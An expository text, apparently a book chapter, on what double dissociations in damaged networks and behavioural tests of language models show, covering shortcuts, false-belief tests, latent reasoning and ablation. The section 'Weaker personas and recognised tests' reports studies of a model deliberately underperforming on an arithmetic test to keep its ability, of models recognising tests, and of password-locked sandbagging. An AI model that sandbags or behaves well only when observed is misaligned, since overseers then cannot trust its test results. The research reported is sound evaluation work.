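Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that the patients in published reports may be the extremes of ordinary variation in the effects of brain damage. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to produce English plurals and past tenses, both regular (*houses*) and irregular (*mice*). They damaged the same trained network 1,065 times, each time removing a different random 3% of its connections.

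The lesions were equally large and differed only in which connections they happened to remove, but their effects varied widely. Some left irregular nouns nearly intact and badly damaged regular verbs, and others did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett did not report how many such opposite pairs there were, but they found them easily in every comparison except the one between regular and irregular verbs, where very few lesions fell at one extreme.

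Selective reporting makes this spread more misleading. If the difference between two scores follows a bell curve, then among 1,065 lesions, one or two should produce a difference more than three standard deviations above the average, and another one or two should produce a difference equally far below it. A researcher who saw all the cases would recognise these as the ends of one distribution. But if neurologists write up only the most unusual patients, their readers will see only the two ends.

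Short tests make extreme scores more common. Juola and Plunkett's network had only 26 irregular nouns to learn, and got 20 of them right before the damage. Because they scored the damaged network as a percentage of its earlier performance, each irregular noun changed the score by five percentage points. There were more than 2,000 regular nouns, so a single word hardly affected that score.

If chance explains these opposite deficits, most patients should lie between the extremes, and researchers can check this by reporting everyone who took the tests. Chance is a weak explanation for patients such as WB, who read 90% of real words but could not read even a simple nonword, unless it can plausibly produce a gap that large. Juola and Plunkett showed that chance can produce opposite deficits in one network, but not that it caused the deficits in any particular pair of patients.

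### Larger networks

By 2005 Bullinaria had come to think that most of the opposite deficits in small networks were artefacts of their size. In a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and 30 hidden units, a single connection often contributed more than the total input to an output unit, because positive and negative contributions largely cancelled out, so cutting that connection could reverse the output. With 100 hidden units this seldom happened. Bullinaria estimated that a realistic simulation needs tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

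When Bullinaria and Chater enlarged their networks, damage no longer made them lose the rule while keeping the exception. Removing units, removing connections, shrinking the weights and adding noise tended to impair performance on irregular items first. Bullinaria concluded that "valid DD does not arise in fully distributed connectionist systems", where DD stands for double dissociation and a *fully distributed* system is one in which no single unit or connection matters much.

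He attributed the remaining one-way effect to how networks learn. When he gave a partly trained reading network extra practice on *dint*, it also got better at *tint*, because both words needed similar changes to the weights. Practice on *pint* made it worse at *tint*, and practice on *comb* made little difference. Training on regular words therefore improves performance on other regular words, which gives them a larger margin of safety, so irregular words fail first when damage reduces the margins.

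Frequent words also gain a larger margin, because the network is trained on them more. This explained why irregular verbs survived damage better than regular ones in Virginia Marchman's model of past tenses, which had seemed to be an exception. She had presented some irregular verbs up to 15 times as often. Bullinaria reproduced the effect by changing the frequencies in his own network.

Bullinaria then found a real exception to his rule. When he presented irregular items about 30 times as often as regular ones, the advantages of frequency and regularity nearly balanced. Light damage then mostly hurt the regular items, whereas heavy damage mostly hurt the irregular ones. By comparing the right amounts of two kinds of damage, removing hidden units and removing connections, he obtained a double dissociation that passed Shallice's stricter test. He wondered whether such a careful balance was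 unnatural, but noted that languages may produce something like it because irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

Bullinaria's result therefore limits what the earlier simulations show, but it doesn't refute them all. Ganis and Chater's network, in which every unit had an equally small effect, also produced opposite deficits, although they built it for that purpose rather than training it. Juola and Plunkett's network had twice as many hidden units as Bullinaria's larger network, but its task was much harder, so it may still have been too small by his standard.

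### What do double dissociations prove?

In "What do double dissociations prove?" (2001), Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone argued that double dissociations prove much less than people think. Researchers look for "pure" cases, patients whose deficit does not come from some other problem. But they need a theory of the mind's modules to decide which other problems would disqualify a patient. Rival theories disagree about this, and each failure to find a pure case can lead researchers to add another condition for purity or divide a module into smaller ones. Van Orden and his colleagues saw no point at which this process would have to stop or the evidence would count against modules altogether.

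In 1994 the philosopher Clark Glymour posed the problem more formally. He treated the mind as a diagram of parts and connections, some of which brain damage deletes, and asked which diagrams we can identify from what patients can and can't do. The answer depends on what we assume beforehand. For example, A and B might each depend only on a part of their own, or they might also share a third part. Either way, a patient can lose A, B, both or neither, so we couldn't distinguish the two designs from a complete list of these patterns. We might be able to distinguish them from the number of patients with each pattern, if we knew how often injuries affect each part.

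Two functions that doubly dissociate could still share almost the whole system. Chater imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. Two small differences in body chemistry are enough to produce this pattern, without separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts.

Davies and the psychologist Max Coltheart reply that these critics are attacking a rule of logic that cognitive neuropsychologists never used. They say the argument from a double dissociation to separate modules has always been an *inference to the best explanation*, in which researchers accept separate modules as a good explanation until someone offers a better one. Davies also replies to Glymour that patient data need not identify the correct theory, but only shift the balance of support between theories, as data do elsewhere in science.

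This seems right about how researchers should argue, but less accurate about how they have argued. Lawrence Weiskrantz did write in 1968 that double dissociations are logically insufficient to prove separate functions. But Teuber had spoken of conclusive proof, and Bullinaria and Chater quote a 1976 paper's claim that double dissociations should at the very least yield a "taxonomy of functional subsystems". The simulations were a useful correction to claims like these.

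If the argument is about the best explanation, its strength depends on the rival explanations available, and Teuber's old condition about the site of the damage becomes useful again. Suppose every patient who has lost A has damage in one place, and every patient who has lost B has damage in another. Random variation between similar lesions could not easily explain that pattern, but a system like Plaut's still could, because its two sets of connections had different functions.

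The *dual-route* theory of reading aloud holds that people have one route that looks up whole words and another that applies rules for turning letters into sounds. It attributes KT's reading problems to damage to the first route and WB's to damage to the second. Mark Seidenberg and Jay McClelland challenged the theory in 1989 with a single network that learned 2,897 words and pronounced over 97% of them correctly, including irregular ones. The network was worse than people at pronouncing nonwords, but later versions largely fixed this.

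That network's successors are versions of the *triangle* model, which has one route directly from letters to sounds and another through meaning. The direct route can learn irregular words as well as regular ones, so damage to the meaning route need not impair the reading of irregular words. To explain KT's case, defenders of the model propose that the direct route never fully learns irregular words in people who get enough help from meaning. They explain WB's by damage to the direct route or to the way the brain represents speech sounds.

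Both theories can explain the double dissociation between KT and WB, so researchers have turned to other patients to decide between them. Some have lost much of their knowledge of word meanings but still read irregular words correctly. Defenders of the triangle model say that these people relied less on meaning before they became ill. Plaut showed in a simulation that networks can differ in this way, but the explanation is hard to check in a patient whose reading nobody tested before the damage.

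## Behavioural tests of neural networks: what a pass and a failure show

The reading models were proposals about people, so their makers decided in advance which routes each model had. Nobody specifies how a large language model will answer a question, so researchers trying to find out have often tested these models as Pfungst tested Hans. Most of their experiments have a close counterpart in work on animals.

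| What the experimenter does | With animals | With neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a cue | Covers an ant's eyes | Hides one of two sentences that a network should compare |
| Makes a cue misleading | Puts an ant on stilts | Picks sentence pairs on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer |
| Changes surface details | Repeats a test with new shapes or colours | Rewrites a well-known story so that the right answer changes |
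| Controls past learning | Gives a chimpanzee a bucket it has never seen anyone wear | Teaches a network invented facts |

### Hiding one of the sentences

*Natural language inference* was a standard test of language understanding in the late 2010s. A system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a large collection of examples, researchers showed paid online workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence of each kind. Networks trained on these examples soon scored above 85%.

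Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. Without the first sentence, the classifier could not determine whether the second followed from it. It still gave the right answer for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, a later collection that covers more kinds of writing. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 35%.

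The workers' writing habits had left clues to the correct answers. They often contradicted a caption by using a word such as *nobody*, or by writing that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. To write a sentence that might or might not be true, they often added a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged this, because their sample answer had puppies running "to catch a stick". *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the same check to ten collections and recommended it for all future ones. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers also do well when they see only the second sentence and a language model wrote it.

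These classifiers show that a system can pass the test without comparing the sentences, but not that the leading systems passed it that way. To check whether they had, Gururangan and colleagues called an example easy if their classifier got it right and hard if it did not. The best of three leading networks scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that most of the networks' success came from the easy examples and that the networks relied heavily on the clues.

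The first part of that conclusion means less than it seems to, because easy examples made up 67% of the test and, on these figures, only about 72% of the network's correct answers. A network that used only the classifier's clues would have got every hard example wrong. This one got 72.7% of them right, so it was comparing the sentences or using clues that the classifier had missed. The 21-point gap between easy and hard examples suggests that the classifier's clues helped too, although the hard examples may also have been harder in other ways.

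### Sentence pairs that mislead a shortcut

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether networks assume that one sentence follows from another whenever all its words appear in the other. The MultiNLI training examples would reward this shortcut, because 2,158 of them fit the rule and only 261 contradict it. The rule fails when the same words are used to say something different. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it.

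They built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The four networks they tested, including Google's BERT, were nearly always right when the shortcut worked. When it failed, the networks scored below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

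A score so far below chance is much better evidence of a shortcut than an ordinary low score. Confusion or guessing would have produced a score of about 50%, whereas the shortcut predicted errors in one direction, as stilts did for the ants. The networks were not labelling every pair as entailment, because they scored between 67% and 84% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. The difficulty of the sentences does not explain the pattern either, since online workers averaged 76% on HANS and did about equally well on both halves, and three expert linguists averaged 97%. However, BERT got 39% of the examples of one misleading construction right, so it was not using the shortcut alone.

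McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, none of which appeared in the test. The retrained networks did very well on HANS, except for one that ignored word order and so could not distinguish some of the pairs. The original failures therefore showed what most of these networks had learned rather than what they could learn, a distinction Pfungst had no way to make with Hans.

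Training a network to avoid one shortcut can teach it another. In one version of the retraining, the researchers left out passive sentences from which the second sentence follows, but included many from which it does not. BERT then scored 0% on the type left out, probably because it had learned that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

*UNMASK* (2026) reports a different way to discourage shortcuts. A program first searches the training data for shortcuts. The network then trains alongside a simple model that uses only those shortcuts, so the network gains little by learning them. The table gives BERT's average scores.

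| Training | Ordinary MultiNLI pairs | All of HANS | HANS pairs on which word overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 84.6% | 52.4% | 9.5% |
| With shortcuts discouraged | 83.7% | 63.8% | 54.3% |

The 54.3% in the last column is close to chance, despite looking like a great improvement, and the results varied widely between training runs. On average, BERT had largely stopped following the shortcut but had not reliably learned the correct rule.

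HANS is now mostly of historical interest, although small models can still fail it. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) used HANS and similar tests on models from Meta and Mistral that had been trained only to predict text. The models did poorly on HANS with no examples but much better with even one, and larger models did better than smaller ones. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 52% for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. That score alone does not show whether Gemma was guessing or using the shortcut. BERT also scored 52% overall, with near-perfect answers on one half of the test and very poor ones on the other.

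Newer tests set other cues in conflict. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) asked 14 models to judge short logical arguments, and compared each answer with both the argument's validity and the believability of its conclusion. For example, "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid but has a believable conclusion. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was correct 99.5% of the time, and its answers agreed with believability 51.6% of the time, about what we would expect if it ignored believability. The answers of Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model from Meta, agreed with believability more often than with validity.

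The best models clearly were not judging arguments by believability, but they may not have worked out each one. Traditional syllogisms come in only 256 forms, and logic textbooks list the valid ones, so a model could have memorised them. To test this, researchers would have to use longer arguments, which have too many forms for anyone to list.

### Altered stories about beliefs

Researchers have given language models many versions of the false-belief stories that psychologists use with children. In one, a person finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model should answer that the person believes the bag contains chocolate. In 2024 the psychologist Michal Kosinski published results for 40 new stories, written so that they could not have been in the models' training data. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Kosinski paired each false-belief story with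 versions in which the person knew the truth. A model got credit only if it answered every version correctly, so one that always answered with the label would have scored zero.

The psychologist Tomer Ullman had reported less encouraging results in 2023. In one of his variations, the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes many such examples in which GPT-3.5 passed the original test but attributed a false belief to the person in the altered version. The transparent bag works like a HANS pair, because a model that has learned how these stories usually go should output "chocolate", while one that infers what the person can see should output "popcorn".

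But a model that represents beliefs perfectly well could also fail because it didn't connect "transparent" with seeing what is inside. Zhiqiang Pi and colleagues tested this possibility by changing one part of the story at a time. When the story stated that the person recognised the contents, the models tended to answer correctly, so Pi and colleagues suggested that some of the failures came from gaps in common sense. *Understanding Large Language Models* favours a similar explanation, noting that a model that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag.

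This weakens Ullman's evidence against the models but doesn't make the original passes stronger evidence for them. If a model passes only when the story says what the person recognises, we still don't know whether it represents a belief or just repeats the relevant sentence. Similar problems occur in other language tests. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found that language models did well on standard tests of which words refer to the same thing, but often failed when the context changed slightly.

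A model could also pass a false-belief test by a method that isn't specific to beliefs. Psychologists have long compared false-belief stories with stories about an outdated photograph. If someone photographs a cat on a chair and the cat then moves to the bed, the photograph still shows it on the chair. A general ability to track records that no longer match the world would be enough for both tasks. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) traces models' success to general mechanisms that detect such mismatches. This resembles Heyes's suggestion that general processes of attention and memory explain some apparent mindreading in animals.

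Other researchers have replaced the stories with tasks in which the model has to act. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play 150 rounds of a game as an employee who could work or shirk. A computer program played the employer, deciding whether to inspect and adapting to what the player seemed to expect. The researchers compared each player's choices with four possible strategies, including repeating whatever had worked well, predicting the employer's next choice from its past ones, and making that prediction while also allowing for how the employer would react to the player.

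The last of these strategies fitted people's choices best. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, earned about as much as people did. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, it adapted to each opponent and did better than people. These games test more than familiarity with a story, because the right choice depends on what the opponent has just done. However, the fitted strategies are only the best of those the researchers considered.

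Earnings alone would have been a poor measure, as one result shows. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash earned 14.2 on average under ordinary instructions. When the researchers asked it to predict the employer's choice and then used the best reply to that prediction, its earnings rose to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so Gemini may have gained by becoming less repetitive.

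### Controlling what the network has learned

An animal's training can determine which mechanism it uses to solve the same task. *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Royka and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which pigeons had to pick the picture that matched a sample. Pigeons trained with a set of 24 pictures memorised the combinations, while those trained with sets of up to 768 learned the general rule.

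Researchers seldom have this much control over an animal's past, and they cannot search its memory for things it should not have seen. With a neural network they can do both. They can search the training data for a shortcut and retrain the network without it, or teach the network facts that nobody has written down. Each method rules out rival mechanisms by ensuring that the network could not have learned them, as the goggles test was supposed to do for chimpanzees.

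Studies of *two-hop* questions use these methods. These questions require two facts, the first of which leads to the second. To say where *Heidi*'s author was born, someone might recall that Johanna Spyri wrote the book and then that she was born in Switzerland. A model that writes out its reasoning can take these steps one at a time. It is harder to find out whether the model can combine the facts without writing anything down, which researchers call *latent* reasoning.

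A correct answer to the *Heidi* question would be weak evidence that the model had retrieved the author's name. The book is set in Switzerland, and "Heidi" and "Switzerland" appear together in many texts, so the model could answer from that association alone.

In a study first released in 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues dealt with this shortcut by excluding questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. Companies keep most training data private, so the researchers searched large public collections of text. They also counted only questions for which a model knew both facts separately. The best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the connecting fact was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year.

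The 80% result is fairly good evidence of latent reasoning, although a search of public text cannot exclude every shortcut. The 5% result is harder to explain. The models knew the facts and could combine others like them, so they had some ability to combine facts, but not a general one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that such failures vary widely between subjects and test conditions.

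Mikita Balesni and colleagues gained tighter control by training GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B on statements about fictional people, so no earlier text could have linked those people to the answers. When both facts were invented and the model had learned them from separate documents, it could not combine them without writing out its reasoning. When one fact was invented and the other was real, models could succeed. For example, a model might learn that a fictional woman's favourite city is Lima, then correctly name the country she would have to visit to see it.

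Balesni and colleagues concluded that language models can reason in two steps without writing out the intermediate step. This conclusion is stronger than Yang's data allow, because Balesni's experiment excludes the shortcut by design instead of relying on a search. They were more cautious about the failures, which are harder to interpret because the facts were invented. A fact normally appears many times in a model's training data, in different contexts, whereas the invented facts came from a short burst of artificial training. The model may have stored them in a form that it could recite but not combine.

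### Leaked tests, unfamiliar rivals and imitation

A language model may have seen a published test and its answers in its training text, which is rarely a concern when psychologists test children. Madaan and colleagues checked for this by searching their own training data for eight-token sequences that also appeared in the tests. They found almost none from HANS, and no sign that overlap had raised the scores of the two models they had trained. This rules out simple copying in those models, but the search would not detect a paraphrase or an article that explains how the trick questions work.

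Someone used to testing people would also miss some rival explanations. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, give the example of networks that identify objects in photographs, sometimes more accurately than people, but can become far less accurate when an image is changed in ways no person would notice. These networks seem to rely mostly on textures and patterns, which usually go with the right object. Sohail and colleagues renamed the moves in rock-paper-scissors J, Q and Z because language models tend to favour particular moves, whatever the opponent does.

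A third difficulty is that training on human data rewards a network for giving the answers people give. The clearest case is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text and trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices people made in them. Centaur predicted people's choices well, including in some experiments that differed from those it was trained on. Binz and colleagues presented it as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition.

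*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) objects that Centaur was trained to match human behaviour, so a match is weak evidence that it works as people do. Suppose, for illustration, that a network with a human-like procedure has a 90% chance of showing some human pattern of errors, and that one with a different procedure has a 10% chance. The pattern then favours the human-like procedure by 9 to 1. If researchers train the second network to copy people's choices, its chance might rise to 85%, and the ratio would fall to about 1.06 to 1.

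Da Pelo and colleagues also examined a task that psychologists use to distinguish habit from planning. A player makes a choice that usually leads to one place and occasionally to another, and may find a reward there. Someone acting from habit repeats any choice that led to a reward, whereas a planner considers whether that choice would normally lead to the rewarded place. In some comparisons, other language models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, even though they had received only a description of the task and no training on those choices. This makes Centaur's match with people less impressive, but it does not show that Centaur's procedure is unlike ours, because the other models might have used the same procedure as Centaur.

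Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, are somewhat more hopeful about breadth. They cite Centaur, which covers many experiments, and point out that chance or a quirk of one task is less likely to explain a match across all of them. That seems right, but imitation could still explain the match if the model's training was equally broad. Their other suggestion is more useful here. They recommend comparing models that differ in one respect, such as their training, to find which features are needed to produce the human pattern. If a model showed that pattern after training on text with no records of it, it could not be imitating such records.

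### When the test causes the failure

Most of the evidence so far has concerned tests that were too easy to pass. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers are less careful when interpreting failures than passes, and call this *anthropocentric bias*. One form is assuming that a model that fails a test lacks the capacity being tested, when something else about the test may have caused the failure. Another is dismissing a success because the model reached the answer in a way that people would not.

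Arithmetic with large numbers is an example of the first. Language models read text as tokens, and one token may contain several digits. Suppose a model splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left. It would read 1234567 as 123, 456 and 7, but 234567 as 234 and 567. Digits with the same place value would fall in different groups, and the model would have to realign them before adding. Voudouris and colleagues report that splitting the digits from the right instead can greatly improve the results. A model that adds much better after this change must already have had some ability that the old format concealed.

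A model's test result also depends on how it has to answer. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether language models could tell grammatical sentences, such as "Every child has studied", from ungrammatical ones, such as "Every child have studied". They asked the models which sentence was better, and also measured which one the models assigned a higher probability. The models often scored higher with the second method. Answering a question about grammar takes an additional skill, which people who speak correctly can also lack. Shah and colleagues warn that the choice of method can reverse a conclusion, so researchers should say in advance how they will turn a model's output into an answer.

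The skills a test should include are not always obvious. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could solve puzzles such as "abc is to abd as ijk is to what?" about as well as people. When Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, the models did much worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled puzzles also require counting along an unfamiliar list, which the models did badly unless they could run a program. Researchers could test the counting separately. If a model counts correctly along the shuffled alphabet but still fails the puzzle, Webb's explanation cannot be right for that model.

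One reported failure disappeared when models received the same help as people. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues compared people and language models on sentences with one clause inside another, in which a verb must agree with a noun several words earlier. People did better on the hardest sentences. Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts because the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. Millière and Rathkopf report that the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples might have taught the models something new, but the practice might equally have taught the people something new, so the original comparison was unfair.

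Two-hop questions stayed difficult, at least for smaller models, after a similar attempt to make the test easier. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with only seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asks for a birth year. For example, a model might read that Ben was born in 1962 and that Dee was born in the same year as Ben, and then be asked for Dee's birth year. Everything the model needs is in the prompt, so poor memory for facts or artificial training cannot explain a failure.

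The researchers trained models with up to 8 billion weights on up to a trillion tokens of ordinary text. Most models scored close to 33%, the score expected from guessing among the three years. Only some of the largest reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the problem.

This failure does not show that the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable, would also fail. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The results are consistent if latent reasoning develops late in training and improves as models grow. *Physics of Language Models* describes this ability as only beginning to appear in its largest models.

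The other bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe concerns success. If a model adds numbers by an unfamiliar but general method, they see no reason to deny that it can add. A table of memorised sums would be different, because it fails on sums that are not in it. A chimpanzee experiment that Rane and colleagues describe shows why this distinction needs testing. More than 90% of the time, the animals chose the picture that matched a sample, but control tests revealed that they had learned 17 separate rules for particular combinations. These rules did not extend to new pictures, which would be a problem even if people used the same method.

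### Weaker personas and recognised tests

Language models learn from text written by experts, beginners and children, and can imitate any of them. In 2024 Jiří Milička and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to play children aged one to six while answering false-belief questions. The older the child, the more often the models answered correctly. Anyone who saw only the answers a model gave while playing a three-year-old would have underestimated its ability.

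Nobody would make that mistake when the instructions name the persona, but a prompt can also suggest a persona by accident. Spelling errors or a story for young children might lead a model to continue in the style of a less able writer. Researchers can check for this by giving the same problem in several styles, or by asking for an expert's answer.

A model may also score lower on a test because of what it has read about the consequences of scoring well. In 2024 the safety organisation Apollo Research gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test, along with documents saying that a high score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic ability. Its accuracy fell from 99% to about a third. The model could do the sums, so its low score reflected its response to the documents.

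Models can sometimes recognise a test without being told it is one. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and conversations, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked models to say which were which. Given a random example of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

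A model that can recognise a test may still behave the same way during one. To find out whether it does, an experimenter has to keep the task the same and change only the signs that it is a test, much as Pfungst kept the problem the same and changed only whether Hans could see him. If the behaviour changes, the test results are a poor guide to what the model does elsewhere. This matters most when researchers test whether a model follows rules or behaves honestly, because a model can pass by behaving well only during tests.

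Further training can reveal some hidden abilities. In another 2024 study, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good answers often made these models do well without it. If a model improves that quickly, it probably had most of the ability already. If it doesn't, the failure is better evidence that the ability is missing, although the new training may have been unsuitable.

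### Rules borrowed from animal research

Psychologists who study animals have made both kinds of mistake for more than a century, and some of them think AI researchers should adopt the precautions that resulted. Voudouris and colleagues use dogs to illustrate how a failed test can mislead. In early tests, an experimenter hid a treat in a container, moved the container out of the dog's sight and left the treat in a new place. Dogs did badly, which seemed to show that they could not keep track of hidden objects. Later researchers found that the container had distracted the dogs, and other tests suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

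Rane and colleagues propose five rules for testing language models:

- Design controls as an opponent of your own hypothesis would.
- Check that the result survives changes to the materials.
- Study how the subject fails, as well as how often.
- Keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about mechanism.
- Adapt the test to the subject.

Some researchers recommend using the word "functional" to describe behaviour without making a claim about the mechanism behind it. Biologists already say that adult meerkats functionally teach their pups to handle prey, because the adults bring injured prey to young pups and do so less as the pups grow. This describes what the adults do without implying that they know what the pups have yet to learn. A model that passes false-belief tests could likewise be described as having a "functional theory of mind".

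They tried their rules on GPT-4o, using transitive inference (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). They first described the order in words, then removed various kinds of help.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three or four letters, with the order stated | 100% |
| Seven animals, in their true order of size | 97% |
| Seven strings of random characters | 92% |
| Seven animals, in the reverse of their true order | 78% |
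| Seven words, with the order learned only from feedback | 40% |

The test with reversed animals also has conflicting cues, because the prompt might describe a mouse as bigger than an elephant. GPT-4o usually followed the prompt, but its real-world knowledge seems to have interfered. It also did better when the two items were further apart in the series, as people, pigeons and monkeys do.

The final test copied the one researchers use with animals. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, learned the neighbouring pairs of words within five trials but performed at about chance on new pairs. Rane and colleagues concluded that it had no general ability to make transitive inferences.

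That conclusion goes too far. If B is correct when it appears with C, and C is correct when it appears with D, it doesn't follow that B is correct when it appears with D, as it would if B were longer than C and C longer than D. The correct choices could form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An animal that prefers B to D is assuming that the items form a single order, or has given B a higher value through association. GPT-4o may have failed because it didn't assume a single order, not because it couldn't reason from one. In a fairer version, the model would be told that the words have a fixed order and would have to learn that order from the feedback.

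## Disabling parts of language models

Some people with *global aphasia*, a near-total loss of language caused by brain damage such as a stroke, can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) combine such cases with evidence from brain scans. The scans show that a network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or think about someone else's beliefs. Mahowald and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of competence. *Formal* competence is getting the form of a language right, as in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" rather than "is asleep". *Functional* competence is using language in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge and social skill.

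Language models in early 2024 were much better at formal tasks than functional ones. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that a model might need mechanisms specialised for form before it could use language as people do. Engineers don't build such mechanisms into ordinary language models, but training might produce them. Researchers can look for them by *ablation*, which means switching off or removing part of a network and testing what the rest can still do.

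### How an ablation works

Most language models are *transformers*, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a *feed-forward block*, which processes the information at each token separately. Every part adds its output to a running total that later parts read, and the final total determines the probability of each possible next token. An ablation takes four steps:

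1. Test the intact model on the target task and on some control tasks.
2. Choose some weights, units or heads, and replace their values with zero, an average or some other substitute.
3. Repeat the tests and record the loss on each task.
4. Do the same with randomly chosen sets of equal size.

The control tasks show whether the damage is specific to the target task, and the random sets show how much harm any damage of that size would do. The random sets may also need to match the target set by layer. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B. Removing the group destroyed 97.1% of the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence, while removing the same number of heads from outside the group destroyed only 2.9%. Removing a third set, matched to the group layer by layer, destroyed 90.5%. But the group included most of the heads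 in 17 layers, so half of the third set had to come from the group itself. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the loss came from damaging those particular heads and how much from damaging those layers.

The replacement value also matters, because zero is rarely neutral. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) analyses this for neurons that help a model judge whether a statement is true. Suppose such a neuron has an activation of 6 for a true statement and 4 for a false version of it, so that 5 would favour neither answer. The false statement puts the neuron one unit below this neutral point, but setting the neuron to 0 puts it five units below. The ablation therefore produces a signal for "false" five times as strong as the normal one, instead of removing the signal.

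Replacing the activation with its average over many statements usually comes closer to the neutral point. A third method, *activation patching*, takes the replacement from a matching input. To study how a model chooses between "is" and "are", a researcher can run it on "The keys on the cabinet" and insert a head's output from "The key on the cabinet". The model produces the inserted value itself when it runs on the second phrase, and the value differs from the original only because the noun is singular.

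*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) criticises an earlier claim to have found a language network in models. The evidence was that the models performed worse when the neurons that responded most differently to sentences and to lists of nonwords were set to zero. But a few neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and selecting for large differences tends to pick them. Zeroing them would probably ruin almost anything the model does, whether or not it involves language.

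### Circuits for formal and functional tasks

Hanna and colleagues looked for the division with a stricter method, which involves finding a *circuit*, a small set of parts and connections that can do a task by itself. For each connection, they estimated how much the model's performance would change if that connection carried its value from a mismatched input, such as the singular version of a plural sentence. They added connections to the circuit in order of estimated effect until it achieved at least 85% of the model's performance while everything outside it carried mismatched values. An ordinary ablation tests whether a part is necessary, but this method also tests whether a set of parts is sufficient.

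They did this in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Five tasks were formal, such as making verbs agree with their subjects and forming the plural of an invented word. Another five were functional, such as naming a country's capital and tracking which object is in which box. The circuits were small. The one for subject–verb agreement used an average of 0.71% of a model's connections.

In the table, overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The last column gives the fraction of performance on one task that the other task's circuit could produce.

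| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median performance with the other task's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The formal circuits did not overlap heavily with each other, and their overlap with the functional circuits was not negligible. Both results count against models having a single network for formal language. The median overlap of 0.11 was still far more than chance, since two random circuits that each used 2% of the connections would have an overlap of about 0.01. Much of what the circuits shared was a set of connections between feed-forward blocks that every task used, but leaving these out only reduced the median overlap to 0.10.

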